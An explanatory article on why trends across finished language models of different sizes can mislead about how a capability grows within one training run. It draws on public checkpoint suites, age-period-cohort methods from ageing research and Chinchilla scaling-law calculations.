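# When cross-model scaling comparisons mislead about how capabilities develop in training

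## Comparing finished models and following one run

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. It gains its abilities during training, when an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside it to improve its predictions. Researchers can study how an ability grows in two ways. In a cross-model comparison, they test different models, usually finished ones of different sizes, and fit a trend across the scores. In within-run tracking, they test one model repeatedly as it trains.

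Comparing finished models and following one run are easy to confuse, because both produce a curve with computing effort on the horizontal axis. The difference matters most for capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping to make biological weapons. A developer partway through a large training run may want to know when such a capability is likely to appear, to test for it in time, but the curve available may well come from smaller models that finished training long ago.

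### A row of models and a single run

Pythia, a set of models from the research group EleutherAI, provides both kinds of evidence. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion (12B) parameters. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and their count, N, is the model's size. Comparing the eight finished models' scores on the same test is a cross-model comparison. The team also saved 154 copies of the 12B model while it was training. Each copy, or checkpoint, is a working model that anyone can download and test, and comparing scores across these checkpoints is within-run tracking.

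Text reaches a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each Pythia model trained on about 300 billion of them (D, in the usual notation) over 143,000 steps. At every step the procedure runs through a batch of about 2.1 million tokens and then adjusts the parameters once. Training compute, C, is the arithmetic all this takes. For a standard language model a simple rule comes close enough:

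C ≈ 6 × N × D

The six stands for roughly two operations per parameter and token to make a prediction, and four more to work out the adjustment.

By this rule, training the 1.4B Pythia model to completion took about 2.5 × 10²¹ operations. The 12B model had used the same amount by about step 17,000, roughly 36 billion tokens into its run. A forecaster who had only finished models might use the 1.4B model's score to estimate what the 12B model could do at that point. This is the stand-in inference, in which a cross-model trend substitutes for the unobserved course of a capability within one run.

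Even model size can be counted in more than one way. For most analyses, Biderman and colleagues recommend leaving out the embedding parameters, which convert between tokens and the model's internal numbers. Without them, the smallest Pythia model has 19 million parameters instead of 70 million, and the largest is about 600 times its size instead of about 170 times.

Training optimizes a single quantity, the loss, which is the model's average error in predicting the next token. In *How a model got its weights*, Trott gives the example of the words "I like my coffee with cream and", where a good model assigns a high probability to "sugar". The error on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of one half gives an error of 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. The average over many tokens usually falls during training. Because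 it combines everything from spelling to arithmetic, researchers measure particular capabilities with separate tests.

*How2Everything* (2026) reports scores from several points in the training of the 32B version of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The test, How2Bench, uses how-to procedures from the web. During pretraining, the long stage of plain text prediction, the model scored 1.8 at step 7,000, 12.3 at step 72,000, 10.9 at step 145,000 and 17.7 at the last step. It scored 35.5 after mid-training, a short stage on selected data during which the developers lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) to zero. This lowering, called annealing, usually improves a model quickly. The model scored 40.6 after post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a text predictor into an assistant.

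The score doubled in a stage that used less than a tenth of the base model's compute. Mid-training changed the data and the learning rate together, so we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed. They do show that it matters whether a model is finished, because a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining hasn't been through the last stages of training.

### The public checkpoint suites

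A checkpoint suite is a set of models, each released with many checkpoints. Pythia remains the most tightly controlled suite across sizes. Its eight models were trained on the same data in the same order, with the same batch size, and saved at the same steps: 0, then powers of two from 1 to 512, then every 1,000 steps. The team also trained a second copy of each size on the data with near-duplicates removed. Among the older suites that Biderman and colleagues surveyed, BLOOM offered as few as eight checkpoints per model and OPT as few as two. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) cites Pythia's coverage of both model size and training time as the reason for using it.

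Even in this suite, not everything is constant. The learning rate falls from 0.001 for the smallest model to 0.00012 for the two largest, in line with common practice, and the number of layers changes with size. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) leaves out the 2.8B model because its checkpoints may not match the documented data order. The suite also predates training on trillions of tokens and training in stages with different data, as Liu, Qiao and colleagues already noted in *LLM360* (2023).

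Liu and colleagues trained two 7B models, Amber and Crystal. For Amber, they shuffled 1.26 trillion tokens of text, split them into 360 chunks and saved a checkpoint for each, so the data mixture stayed the same throughout. Crystal was trained in three stages: general text, then text with code, then mostly Python and web code. They also report problems with Amber's run. The loss calculation broke down on four chunks, which the team skipped. The software also failed to save the optimiser's state (the running averages that guide each weight update), so that state was reset at every restart.

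The OLMo models are larger and closer to current practice. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes versions with 7B, 13B and 32B parameters. These form a model family, meaning models of several sizes built by one developer with one recipe, though the recipe varies somewhat between sizes. The 13B model had three times the peak learning rate of the 7B model and twice its batch size. The 32B model uses a different form of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates tokens to one another. Training also ended in an unusual way. The team ran mid-training several times from the same point, with the data in different orders, and averaged the resulting models. A finished OLMo 2 model is therefore not the last checkpoint of any single training run.

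In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released every intermediate checkpoint for a 7B and a 32B model, across pretraining, mid-training and a further stage on long documents. The largest run with public checkpoints described here is from *Apertus*, a Swiss project in which Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) trained one architecture at 8B and 70B on 15 trillion tokens, with about 40% of the data in languages other than English. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) continued both runs with text, images and audio, so the original finished models are now intermediate checkpoints in longer runs.

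None of these suites shows how much of a curve is due to chance. To measure this, researchers repeat a run with a different seed, the random starting point that sets the initial parameters and usually the order of the data. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, brought five small Pythia sizes up to ten seeds each. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 text collections, 14 sizes and three seeds. All three seeds ran to the end only at the largest size, 1B, where the standard deviation in accuracy between seeds reached two percentage points for some text collections.

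| Suite | Sizes | Tokens per model | Checkpoints | Main feature for comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 8, from 70M to 12B | 300 billion | 154 per model | Same data order and batch size at every size |
| PolyPythias | 5, from 14M to 410M | 300 billion | 154 per run | Ten seeds per size |
| DataDecide | 14, from 4M to 1B | 100 per parameter | Over 30,000 in all | 25 text collections, three seeds |
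| Amber | 7B | 1.26 trillion | 360 | One even mixture of data |
| Crystal | 7B | 1.4 trillion | 143 | Three stages with different data |
| OLMo 2 | 7B, 13B, 32B | 4.05, 5.6 and 6.6 trillion | Thousands in all | Recipe varies with size |
| OLMo 3 | 7B, 32B | Up to 5.9 trillion in pretraining | All intermediate ones | Three stages before post-training |
| Apertus 1.0 | 8B, 70B | 15 trillion | Intermediate ones | One architecture at two sizes |

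Researchers often combine model suites. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, followed 91 simple tasks across nine models from Pythia, OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Amber and Crystal. Combining suites broadens the evidence but does not create a single series of models that differ only in size. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, used OLMo 2 as a check on Pythia and warned that it is not another size of Pythia, since its architecture, tokenizer, data, optimiser and schedule all differ.

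No public suite offers frontier scale, repeated runs of large models, or Pythia's control over data order combined with a modern multi-stage recipe. According to *Apertus 1.5*, the most capable models are available only through proprietary interfaces, and even the strongest open releases usually include the final parameters but not the data or the recipe. The ten-seed runs stop at 410 million parameters and DataDecide stops at one billion. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten 7B runs by another team, but those checkpoints never became public. The large models in the table each have a single run.

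Released checkpoints are also sparse at both ends of training. For OLMo 3, He and colleagues found no checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000 of pretraining, and in SmolLM3, another open model, the checkpoints are about 94 billion tokens apart. Post-training checkpoints can be even sparser. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists seven released checkpoints in total for the 7B instruction-following version of OLMo 2.

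### Why finished models stand in for runs

Researchers often compare finished models instead of following one training run, largely because finished models are easier to get. Anyone can download or query a finished model, while companies that train frontier models keep the checkpoints private. Liu and colleagues observed in *LLM360* that researchers without checkpoints must either study the final model or start training from scratch, and that developers tended to disclose less about the more capable recent models.

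Training a large model from scratch is expensive. Ettinger and colleagues put the 32B OLMo 3 at about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, or $2.75 million at a rental price of two dollars per processor-hour. By the 6ND rule, its pretraining took more than eight thousand times the compute of the smallest Pythia model. Small models can also provide results before a large run begins, whereas getting a checkpoint from the large run requires paying for the training up to that point.

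Developers have good reason to trust small models for some purposes. Loss follows a regular curve as size and compute grow. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that laboratories use this regularity to plan training runs and to spot problems early in a run. Magnusson and colleagues describe small trial runs as common practice for choosing training data. OpenAI used smaller runs to predict some results of its much larger GPT-4 run before it finished.

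These uses mostly involve predicting a finished large model from finished small ones. The stand-in inference uses finished small models to describe an unfinished large one. Success at the first task does not guarantee success at the second, because a curve can predict a model's final score correctly and still be wrong about how the score changed during training.

### The inference as an argument

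Written out in full, the stand-in inference needs five premises.

1. Compute spent on size and compute spent on longer training have the same effect.
2. Failing that, equal loss means equal capability.
3. The models in the comparison differ in nothing else that matters.
4. One finished run per size shows the typical path, including when abilities arrive and whether they stay.
5. The test measures the same thing at every size and every checkpoint.

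The conclusion is that a finished model has about the same capability as a checkpoint of a larger model with the same compute or the same loss. A forecaster needs only one of the first two premises, but all three of the others.

The cross-size slope is the change in a measure per tenfold increase in compute when the extra compute is used to train a larger model. The within-run slope is the change per tenfold increase when the extra compute is used to train the same model for longer. Premise 1 requires the two slopes to match and the two curves to lie at the same height. In the Pythia example, the finished 1.4B model had trained on about 214 tokens per parameter and the 12B checkpoint on about three, a difference that should not matter if the premise holds.

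A trend across finished models of different sizes can also include the effect of longer training. This happens in DataDecide, where training tokens grow in proportion to parameters, so ten times the compute means about 3.2 times the size and 3.2 times the data. In Pythia, every model trained on the same number of tokens, so ten times the compute means ten times the size.

Premise 2 replaces compute with loss, which developers can watch as a run proceeds. The forecaster reads off the loss at a checkpoint and looks up how well finished models with that loss do on the test. Magnusson and colleagues use a two-step formula that shows the idea at work:

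L(C) = A / C^α + E

Acc(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

The first line predicts loss from compute, with loss falling towards a floor E as compute grows. The second converts loss into test accuracy along an S-shaped curve. The remaining letters are constants that they fitted to data. They fitted the first line only to fully trained models, because the learning-rate schedule affects the loss of intermediate checkpoints and would have required extra terms. For the second line they pooled finished models and intermediate checkpoints, and using a single curve for both applies premise 2.

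The third premise concerns how the models were made. Magnusson and colleagues point out that off-the-shelf models vary in data, optimiser and design together, so a trend across them may reflect any of these. Researchers who study human ageing call such differences between groups cohort effects.

Premise 4 concerns what final scores leave out. A finished model provides one score from the end of one training run. A forecaster who treats a series of these scores as a record of how a capability develops during training has to assume that nothing important rose and fell along the way, and that another seed would have given much the same result. Tracking checkpoints within a run removes the need for the first assumption but not the second. *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad, 2026) follows seven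 checkpoints of OLMo 3 and eleven of Apertus, but declines to draw general conclusions about training trends from a single run of each.

The last premise concerns test scores, which depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools or light fine-tuning that testers use to get a model to show what it can do. A finished assistant can follow an instruction to pick answer A, B, C or D. An early checkpoint of a larger model may know the answer but fail to give it in that form, and testers could not tell this from ignorance by the score alone.

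## What research on ageing learned from the same problem

Psychologists study how the mind changes with age in two ways, which match the two ways of studying language models. In a cross-sectional study, they test people of different ages at about the same time and compare the groups. In a longitudinal study, they test the same people again as they grow older. Comparing 30-year-olds with 70-year-olds takes a few weeks, while following the 30-year-olds to 70 takes forty years. Many researchers have therefore taken the differences between age groups to show how people change.

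The two methods gave conflicting results almost from the start. Salthouse (2009), in *When does age-related cognitive decline begin?*, writes that researchers around 1930 compared adults between 18 and 50 on the Army Alpha, an early intelligence test, and found lower scores at older ages. But a book from 1928 described people between 16 and 45 whose scores rose over five to nine years.

### Age, period and cohort

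A 70-year-old grew up in a different time from a 30-year-old, perhaps with less schooling and poorer health care, and may have scored no higher on the same test at 30 than she does now. People born at about the same time form a cohort, and a difference that comes from their shared history is called a cohort effect.

K. Warner Schaie, a psychologist at the University of Washington, found this problem in his own data. He had tested adults for his doctoral dissertation in 1956. In 1963 he retested as many of them as he could find and also tested a new random sample, partly to check whether having taken the test before made a difference. *The Seattle Longitudinal Study of Adult Cognitive Development* (Schaie and Willis, 2010) reports that the new sample showed the same pattern as the 1956 one, but the results from the people he had retested differed on how high abilities peak and how fast they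 decline. Schaie held back the findings until he had a model that could explain the discrepancy, and he published that model in 1965.

The model separates age and cohort from period, meaning conditions at the time of the test that affect everyone, such as a pandemic. Ghisletta (2025), in *Challenges and opportunities of psychological aging research*, explains that every simple study design holds one of these constant and cannot separate the effects of the other two. The table below extends Masche and van Dulmen's (2004) example of a 1991 study of people aged 13, 18 and 23.

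| Year of birth | Age in 1991 | Age in 1996 | Age in 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 13 | 18 | 23 |
| 1973 | 18 | 23 | 28 |
| 1968 | 23 | 28 | 33 |

A cross-sectional study covers one column. Everyone takes the test in the same year, but the older people also belong to earlier cohorts. A longitudinal study covers one row, so the cohort stays the same, but ten years of ageing coincide with ten years of historical change. A time-lag study covers the diagonal of 23-year-olds, so age is constant while cohort and period change together.

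The Seattle study has continued for decades, adding new random samples as it retests earlier participants. Schaie and Willis report no reliable average decline before age 60, and reliable decline in every ability by 74. More recent phases show small declines during the fifties in some cohorts. The average loss is less than 0.2 standard deviations before 60 and about one standard deviation by 81 (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread). Cohort differences varied in size and direction from one ability to another. A cross-sectional study could therefore overstate the change in one ability and understate it in another, and no single correction would fix both.

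### Who is left to test

Selective survival can also distort comparisons between ages, because people who live to old age may differ from those who die earlier. Suppose half of a group scores 60 on a test, the other half scores 40, and nobody's score ever changes. By old age, four fifths of the low scorers have died but only one fifth of the high scorers, so the average has risen from 50 in the original group to 56 among the survivors. A cross-sectional study would therefore find higher average scores in old age, even though nobody improved.

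Longitudinal studies also lose people, through dropout as well as death. *Cognition in Healthy Aging* (Sánchez-Izquierdo and Fernández-Ballesteros, 2021) reports on a study of people over 90 in which 11% died and 34% dropped out within 6 to 14 months, leaving 55% for the second assessment. At the start, 90% of those who later died had not met the study's criteria for successful ageing, while more than half of those who returned had met them. Comparing each person only with their own earlier score avoids some of the error, but the result still applies only to the kind of person who returns. Ghisletta recommends adding new random samples at later rounds to make up for the losses.

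### The dispute over when decline begins

Testing someone twice creates a further problem, because people get better at tests they have taken before. Salthouse, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, argued in 2009 that these practice effects had masked real decline in the longitudinal studies.

He gave twelve tests to 2,350 adults aged 18 to 60. Average scores fell steadily with age, by about one standard deviation across that range on speed and spatial tests and by 0.6 to 0.7 on reasoning and memory tests. But the 729 people who returned after an average of two and a half years mostly held steady or improved. On the reasoning and spatial tests, the median cross-sectional difference was equivalent to a loss of 0.05 standard deviations every two and a half years, while the median longitudinal change was a gain of 0.08. Another 139 people repeated the tests within about two weeks, too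 soon for ageing to matter, and improved by considerably more than the cross-sectional loss.

Salthouse also cited animal studies. Laboratory rats grow up in nearly constant conditions, so cohort effects should be small, yet several studies of maze learning found that old and young rats differed more than the same rats changed as they aged. Brain volume, which practice shouldn't affect, showed longitudinal declines at least as large as cross-sectional ones.

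In a reply to Salthouse, Schaie (2009) accused him of the "cross-sectional fallacy". He wrote that differences between ages could equal changes with age only if the environment stayed perfectly stable and successive cohorts performed equally well at the same age, and that nobody had produced data that met those conditions. He also objected to the two-week retest, because a change over two weeks mixes practice with ordinary fluctuation. The accepted method compares random groups of the same age, one taking the test for the first time and the other for the second. Salthouse had compared first-time and second-time test takers, but he recruited them through advertisements and referrals rather than at random.

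A better test of the two explanations compares different people from the same cohort who all take the test for the first time, but in different years. This removes both cohort differences and practice effects. Salthouse (2014) gives an example from the Betula Project, a Swedish study of memory, using a scale with a standard deviation of 10. People born in 1949 scored 56.41 at age 40 and 58.49 when they returned at 45, a gain of 2.08. Others born that year who were first tested at 45 scored only 55.14, which implies a loss of about 1.26. On these figures, practice raised scores by more than three points. Cross-sectional comparisons of 40- and 45-year-olds also showed losses, of 0.99 in 1989 and 2.40 in 1994. Salthouse describes the calculation as crude because it uses group averages from only two occasions.

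Salthouse (2019) found the same pattern in a larger study of his own, *Trajectories of Normal Cognitive Aging*, which compared cross-sectional data on 5,098 adults with data on 1,598 people who took the tests three times. He also compared people from the same birth cohort who were tested for the first time at different ages. For memory and reasoning up to about age 65, the trend in these comparisons resembled the cross-sectional trend much more than the longitudinal one. All three methods showed vocabulary rising until people were in their sixties.

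Longitudinal data can show early decline as well. *Timing of cognitive decline onset and life-course trajectories* pools data on 14,389 adults from China, the United States and the Czech Republic, followed for an average of eight years. The group aged 31 to 40 at the start lost an average of 1.2 points on a 100-point scale, and decline accelerated sharply after 60.

This evidence favours Salthouse on the direction of change in memory, reasoning and speed before 60, though the early losses are small. It does not show that cross-sectional studies are reliable in general, because comparing fresh samples across years does not remove period effects and depends on recruiting similar people each time. But it does show that when the two kinds of study disagree, the longitudinal result can be the misleading one. In an extreme case of repeated testing, researchers at Duke University gave some adults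 the same intelligence test as many as eleven times. *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age* cites practice and the loss of low scorers as reasons to distrust longitudinal data, and notes that statistical corrections for these problems remain controversial.

### Separating differences from changes

When a study includes people of different ages and tests each of them more than once, a regression can estimate both slopes together:

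y_ij = b0 + bC x_i1 + bL (x_ij − x_i1) + error

Here y_ij is the score of person i on test j, x_i1 is her age at the first test and x_ij is her age at test j. The coefficient bC is the cross-sectional slope, the difference in score between people whose ages at the first test differ by a year. The coefficient bL is the longitudinal slope, the change in one person's score per year since her first test. The equation reduces to an ordinary regression on age if the two slopes are equal, but if they differ, the ordinary regression gives a single slope that mixes them.

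Take three people who each gain one point over ten years.

| Person | First test | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 at age 30 | 101 at age 40 |
| B | 90 at age 50 | 91 at age 60 |
| C | 80 at age 70 | 81 at age 80 |

Everyone improves by 0.1 points a year, so bL is +0.1. Each extra year of starting age goes with a score half a point lower, so bC is −0.5. Fitting one line through all six scores gives a slope of −0.45, a steady decline in a group where no one declined. When everyone has the same gap between tests, the pooled slope is a weighted average:

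pooled slope = w × bC + (1 − w) × bL

The weight w is the variance of the starting ages divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the time since the first test. In the example it is 267 / (267 + 25), or 0.91, so the cross-sectional slope dominates. If the same three people had waited forty years between tests, improving at the same rate, the weight would be 0.4 and the pooled slope −0.14. The pooled slope therefore depends on how the researcher spaced the tests, even when the people and their rates of change stay the same.

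In *Age Differences, Age Changes, and Generalizability in Marathon Running by Master Athletes*, Stones (2019) applied an equation of this form to 1,793 times by 688 of the fastest older marathon runners. An equation that split age into age at entry and years since entry fitted the times better than one that used age alone. A version that used birth date and race date instead fitted worse than age alone, so the fit depends on how a researcher defines the cohort.

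### Why data alone can't separate all three effects

The cross-sectional slope bC is not itself a cohort effect. It contains ageing as well, and the longitudinal slope contains ageing plus anything else that changed between the tests. The difficulty comes from an identity:

age = period − cohort

Someone born in 1970 and tested in 2020 is 50, give or take a birthday, and knowing any two of the numbers gives the third. Suppose ageing, period and cohort each have a steady effect per year, written α, π and γ. If everyone joins the study in the same year and practice has no effect, then:

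bC = α − γ

bL = α + π

The minus sign is there because people who are a year older were born a year earlier. The two equations have three unknowns. A time-lag study adds no information, since its slope, π + γ, equals bL minus bC. The slopes from the example, −0.5 and +0.1, fit all of the following explanations equally well.

| Explanation | Ageing (α) | Period (π) | Cohort (γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
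| No period effect | +0.1 | 0 | +0.6 |
| No cohort effect | −0.5 | +0.6 | 0 |
| Some of each | −0.2 | +0.3 | +0.3 |

A larger sample would not help, because adding any number to α and γ and subtracting it from π leaves every predicted score unchanged. The ambiguity affects only straight-line trends, so researchers can still locate a bend, such as faster decline after 60. To separate the straight-line trends, they have to assume that one effect is zero, or replace a label such as birth year with measured causes such as years of schooling.

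The dispute between Schaie and Salthouse has nearly this structure. With a single retest, practice enters the equations the same way a period effect does. Schaie's interpretation resembles the explanation with no period effect, and Salthouse's resembles the one with no cohort effect. Fresh samples helped because practice, unlike history, affects only people who have taken the test before.

The cross-sequential design follows several cohorts at once, so it covers the whole table of birth years and test years instead of one row or column. In the earlier example, ten years of testing cover ages 13 to 33, and all three cohorts include people who are 23 at some point. If the cohorts' scores at 23 agree and their curves join smoothly, researchers have some reason to treat them as one long curve. If the scores differ, the size of the difference shows the combined effect of cohort and period. Ghisletta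 notes that such designs only partially separate the effects of age, cohort and period, and that researchers must still test whether the cohorts follow the same course.

### When an average describes an individual

Even a correct average trend may not describe any individual. Psychologists discuss this problem in terms of ergodicity, a concept Peter Molenaar brought from statistical physics into the study of development. In his usage, a process is ergodic when variation between people at one time has the same structure as variation within one person over time. This requires everyone to follow the same dynamics, and the mean, the variance and the relations between successive measurements to stay constant over time.

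Growth breaks the second requirement because the mean changes, so strictly speaking no developing ability is ergodic. *Beyond Structure and Change*, a paper on intellectual development, describes a middle position in which an average trajectory fits a population well without necessarily fitting any child. Suppose every child takes at most a week to learn to ride a bicycle, at some age between four and eight. A survey would show the share of riders rising gradually over four years. The averages would show the shape of each child's growth if the children's curves differed only in height and there were no cohort effects or selective losses.

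Correlations between abilities raise the same problem. Children with bigger feet know more words because feet and vocabularies both grow with age, but among ten-year-olds, shoe size barely predicts vocabulary. *Understanding ageing* therefore discourages using mixed-age samples to study whether two aspects of ageing are connected, and suggests that narrow-age samples may be better. Hsieh and Yang (2021), in *Two-Year Follow-Up Study of the Relationship Between Brain Structure and Cognitive Control*, scanned and tested 102 adults twice, about two years apart. They reproduced most of the familiar effects of age in the cross-sectional data, but found far fewer links between changes in the brain and changes in performance. Two years is a short time for measurable change and 102 people is a small sample, so some of the missing links may have been too weak to detect.

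### How often the two methods agree

In *Design and model choices shape inference of age-varying genetic effects*, Schoeler, Wiegrebe and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods across 31 traits in the UK Biobank, a health study of about half a million people. The traits ranged from cognition and body measurements to coffee intake. The cross-sectional estimates used data from up to 498,845 participants, and the longitudinal estimates used data from up to 99,459 who had come back at least once.

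Across the 31 traits, the cross-sectional age effects explained about 71% of the variance in the longitudinal effects. Traits that differed more between younger and older people usually also changed more within people as they aged. Cross-sectional effects are therefore reasonable evidence for ranking traits by how much they change, but the estimate for any single trait can be far off. For the number of medications people took, for example, the cross-sectional slope was 0.03 per year and the longitudinal slope was 0.01.

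The two slopes had opposite signs for seven traits, mostly habits such as smoking, drinking and exercise. Smoking and alcohol use appeared to increase with age in the cross-sectional data, but the same people cut down when followed over time. Schoeler and colleagues attribute 90.8% of the variance in the discrepancies to cohort effects, compared with 2.8% to selective participation and 0.9% to curved age trends. The age-period-cohort identity applies here too. If smoking was falling at every age during the follow-up years, the longitudinal slopes include that fall, and part of what looks like a cohort effect is a period effect.

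The team also studied 57 genetic variants whose influence on a trait changes with age. The two methods agreed on the direction of the change for 84% of the variants, but their estimates of its size had a correlation of only 0.51. In both analyses, the cross-sectional data showed the direction of change more reliably than its size.

### From people to models

These ideas carry over to language models almost term by term.

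| Ageing research | Language models |
|---|---|
| A person | A training run |
| Age | Tokens trained on so far (D) |
| Cohort | Size (N), data and recipe |
| Period | Test version, prompts and software at the time of testing |
| Selective survival and drop-out | Developers' choice of which models and checkpoints to release |
| Longitudinal study | Within-run tracking |
| Cross-sequential design | A checkpoint suite with several sizes |

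Whether a cross-model comparison resembles a cross-sectional study of ageing depends on the models. It does in DataDecide, where larger models trained on more tokens, so age and cohort vary together. Pythia's eight finished models are all the same age. A forecaster who reads their scores as a growth curve is like a psychologist who tests 40-year-olds from eight cohorts and attributes the differences to ageing. Comparing model families adds cohort effects from data and architecture.

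Selective release can distort comparisons between models much as selective survival distorts comparisons between age groups. Developers are more likely to publish a run that went well than one that failed, so a trend across public models may describe only the successes. The caution about correlations also applies, because two benchmark scores can rise together across models of very different sizes without being connected in the training of any one model.

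The between-within regression also has a counterpart, with logarithms because compute, size and tokens vary over such wide ranges:

score = b0 + bN log N + bD log D + error

With base-10 logarithms, bN is the cross-size slope and bD is the within-run slope. Premise 1 of the stand-in inference requires them to be equal. The 6ND rule adds an identity much like the one for age:

log C = log 6 + log N + log D

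No regression can estimate separate effects for compute, size and tokens, since any two determine the third. This is less serious for models than for people. Ageing, upbringing and current events can each affect a person in their own way, but training compute is just the product of size and tokens, so a forecaster can leave it out of the equation without losing anything. But compute has no single effect to estimate. A slope fitted to log C averages the effects of size (bN) and tokens (bD), with weights that depend on how much N and D vary among the models. Pythia's finished models were all trained on the same number of tokens, so the slope across them equals bN and provides no information about bD.

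Training a model differs from ageing in ways that mostly favour the AI researcher. No one can assign people to a birth year, but developers can choose N and D and train every combination they can afford. Testing a saved checkpoint does not change it, so researchers can repeat a test without practice effects, although test questions that leak into the training data can still inflate later scores. Researchers can also repeat a training run with only the seed changed, which they cannot do with a person's life.

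Following one run does not isolate the effect of tokens either. As the token count rises, the learning rate falls and the data may change, just as the world changes while a person ages. A developer can separate these effects by copying a checkpoint partway through training, annealing the copy, and comparing it with the original.

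## Does a larger model gain the same things as a longer run?

A developer can raise training compute tenfold by making a model ten times larger or by training it ten times longer. Under Premise 1 of the stand-in inference, the two are interchangeable. We can check this for loss with a formula and some arithmetic. No formula works as well for particular abilities, so the evidence there comes from experiments.

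### A formula for loss

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens each. They described the final losses with this formula:

L = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because no one can fully predict the next word. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is that from its limited training. A larger model shrinks only the second term, while longer training shrinks only the third. Researchers call the formula the Chinchilla law, after a 70B model that DeepMind trained using the results.

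DeepMind's published constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from a graph in the original paper, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. They found that DeepMind's fitting software had stopped before it reached the best fit, which the DeepMind team later confirmed. The original constants implied that the best use of compute was about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20. The refitted law agrees with the figure of 20:

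L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

Fits of this kind are delicate. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which starts from a grid of guesses (4,500 combinations for this formula) and keeps the best result. Besiroglu and colleagues report standard errors of 0.02 for each exponent, but 125 for the constant A and 1,293 for the constant B. The large errors matter less than they seem to, because a higher constant with a higher exponent gives nearly the same curve over the range of the data.

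### The two slopes

Differentiating the law with respect to the base-10 logarithm of compute gives the cross-size slope if the number of tokens stays fixed, and the within-run slope if the size stays fixed:

cross-size slope = −2.303 × a × A / N^a

within-run slope = −2.303 × b × B / D^b

The factor 2.303 is the natural logarithm of ten, and the minus signs are there because loss falls. The cross-size slope depends only on model size, and the within-run slope depends only on how much text the model has processed so far.

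The slopes are equal when the developer has divided the compute between size and tokens in the best way. Suppose she has a fixed budget and makes the model 1% larger, which leaves about 1% fewer tokens. The loss falls by 0.01 × a × A / N^a because of the extra size and rises by 0.01 × b × B / D^b because of the missing text. If the first amount is greater, the change was worth making, and if the second is greater, she should do the reverse. At the best division, neither change helps:

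a × A / N^a = b × B / D^b

This is also the condition for equal slopes, and researchers call a model that meets it compute-optimal. With the refitted constants and 300 billion tokens, the compute-optimal size is about 15 billion parameters.

The table applies the law to two of the Pythia sizes. The losses are only illustrative, because Pythia used different text from DeepMind.

| Starting point | Loss | Loss with ten times the size | Loss with ten times the tokens |
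|---|---|---|---|
| 160M parameters, 300B tokens | 2.625 | 2.253 | 2.550 |
| 12B parameters, 300B tokens | 2.100 | 2.017 | 2.025 |

For the 12B model, ten times the compute lowers the loss by nearly the same amount whether it is used for a larger model (about 0.083) or more training tokens (about 0.075). For the 160M model, the reductions are 0.372 and 0.075, a fivefold difference. Before the increase, 0.676 of the 160M model's loss comes from its limited size and only 0.132 from its limited training. Even unlimited text could remove no more than 0.132, about a third of the reduction from a tenfold larger model.

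The large gap for small models doesn't depend on the refit. At 160M, DeepMind's original constants give loss reductions of 0.36 for size and 0.11 for tokens. At 12B they give 0.08 for size and 0.11 for tokens, which reverses the refit's order, so we can't use the law to tell whether adding parameters or adding tokens is slightly better near the optimum.

### When finished models trace a run

Premise 1 compares a finished small model with a checkpoint of a larger one, so the two differ in both size and number of training tokens. The next table uses the refitted law to compare models that finished training at 300 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at the same compute from two larger models' 300-billion-token runs.

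| Finished model | Its loss | 12B checkpoint at the same compute | 1.4B checkpoint at the same compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 2.62 | 2.61 | 2.43 |
| 410M | 2.44 | 2.42 | 2.34 |
| 1.4B | 2.27 | 2.26 | 2.27 (finished) |

The losses of the finished models almost exactly match those of checkpoints from the 12B run. Having too few parameters raises a small model's loss about as much as having too little training raises the matching checkpoint's. This happens because the exponents a and b are nearly equal and the 12B run ends at 25 tokens per parameter, close to the optimum.

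The 1.4B run ends far past the optimum, where finished models are a poor guide to how its loss changes during training. If we treated them as points on a single training curve, we would expect the loss to fall from 2.62 to 2.27 over the last ninefold increase in compute. The scaling law predicts a fall from only 2.43 to 2.27. The cross-model trend shows more than twice this improvement because it starts from the 160M model, which is much worse than the 1.4B checkpoint at the same compute.

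For loss, then, premise 1 can hold over most of a run if the small models trained on as many tokens as the large one and the large one finishes near its optimum. Even in this case the match is only approximate, because real checkpoints depart from the law while their learning rate is still high.

### Training past the optimum

Most developers now train well past the optimum. A smaller model costs less every time someone uses it, and the savings can repay the extra training. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024) calls training past the optimum over-training and gives the example of LLaMA-2 7B, which Meta trained on 290 tokens per parameter. The 7B version of OLMo 2 was trained on nearly 580 tokens per parameter, and the 8B Apertus model on 1,875.

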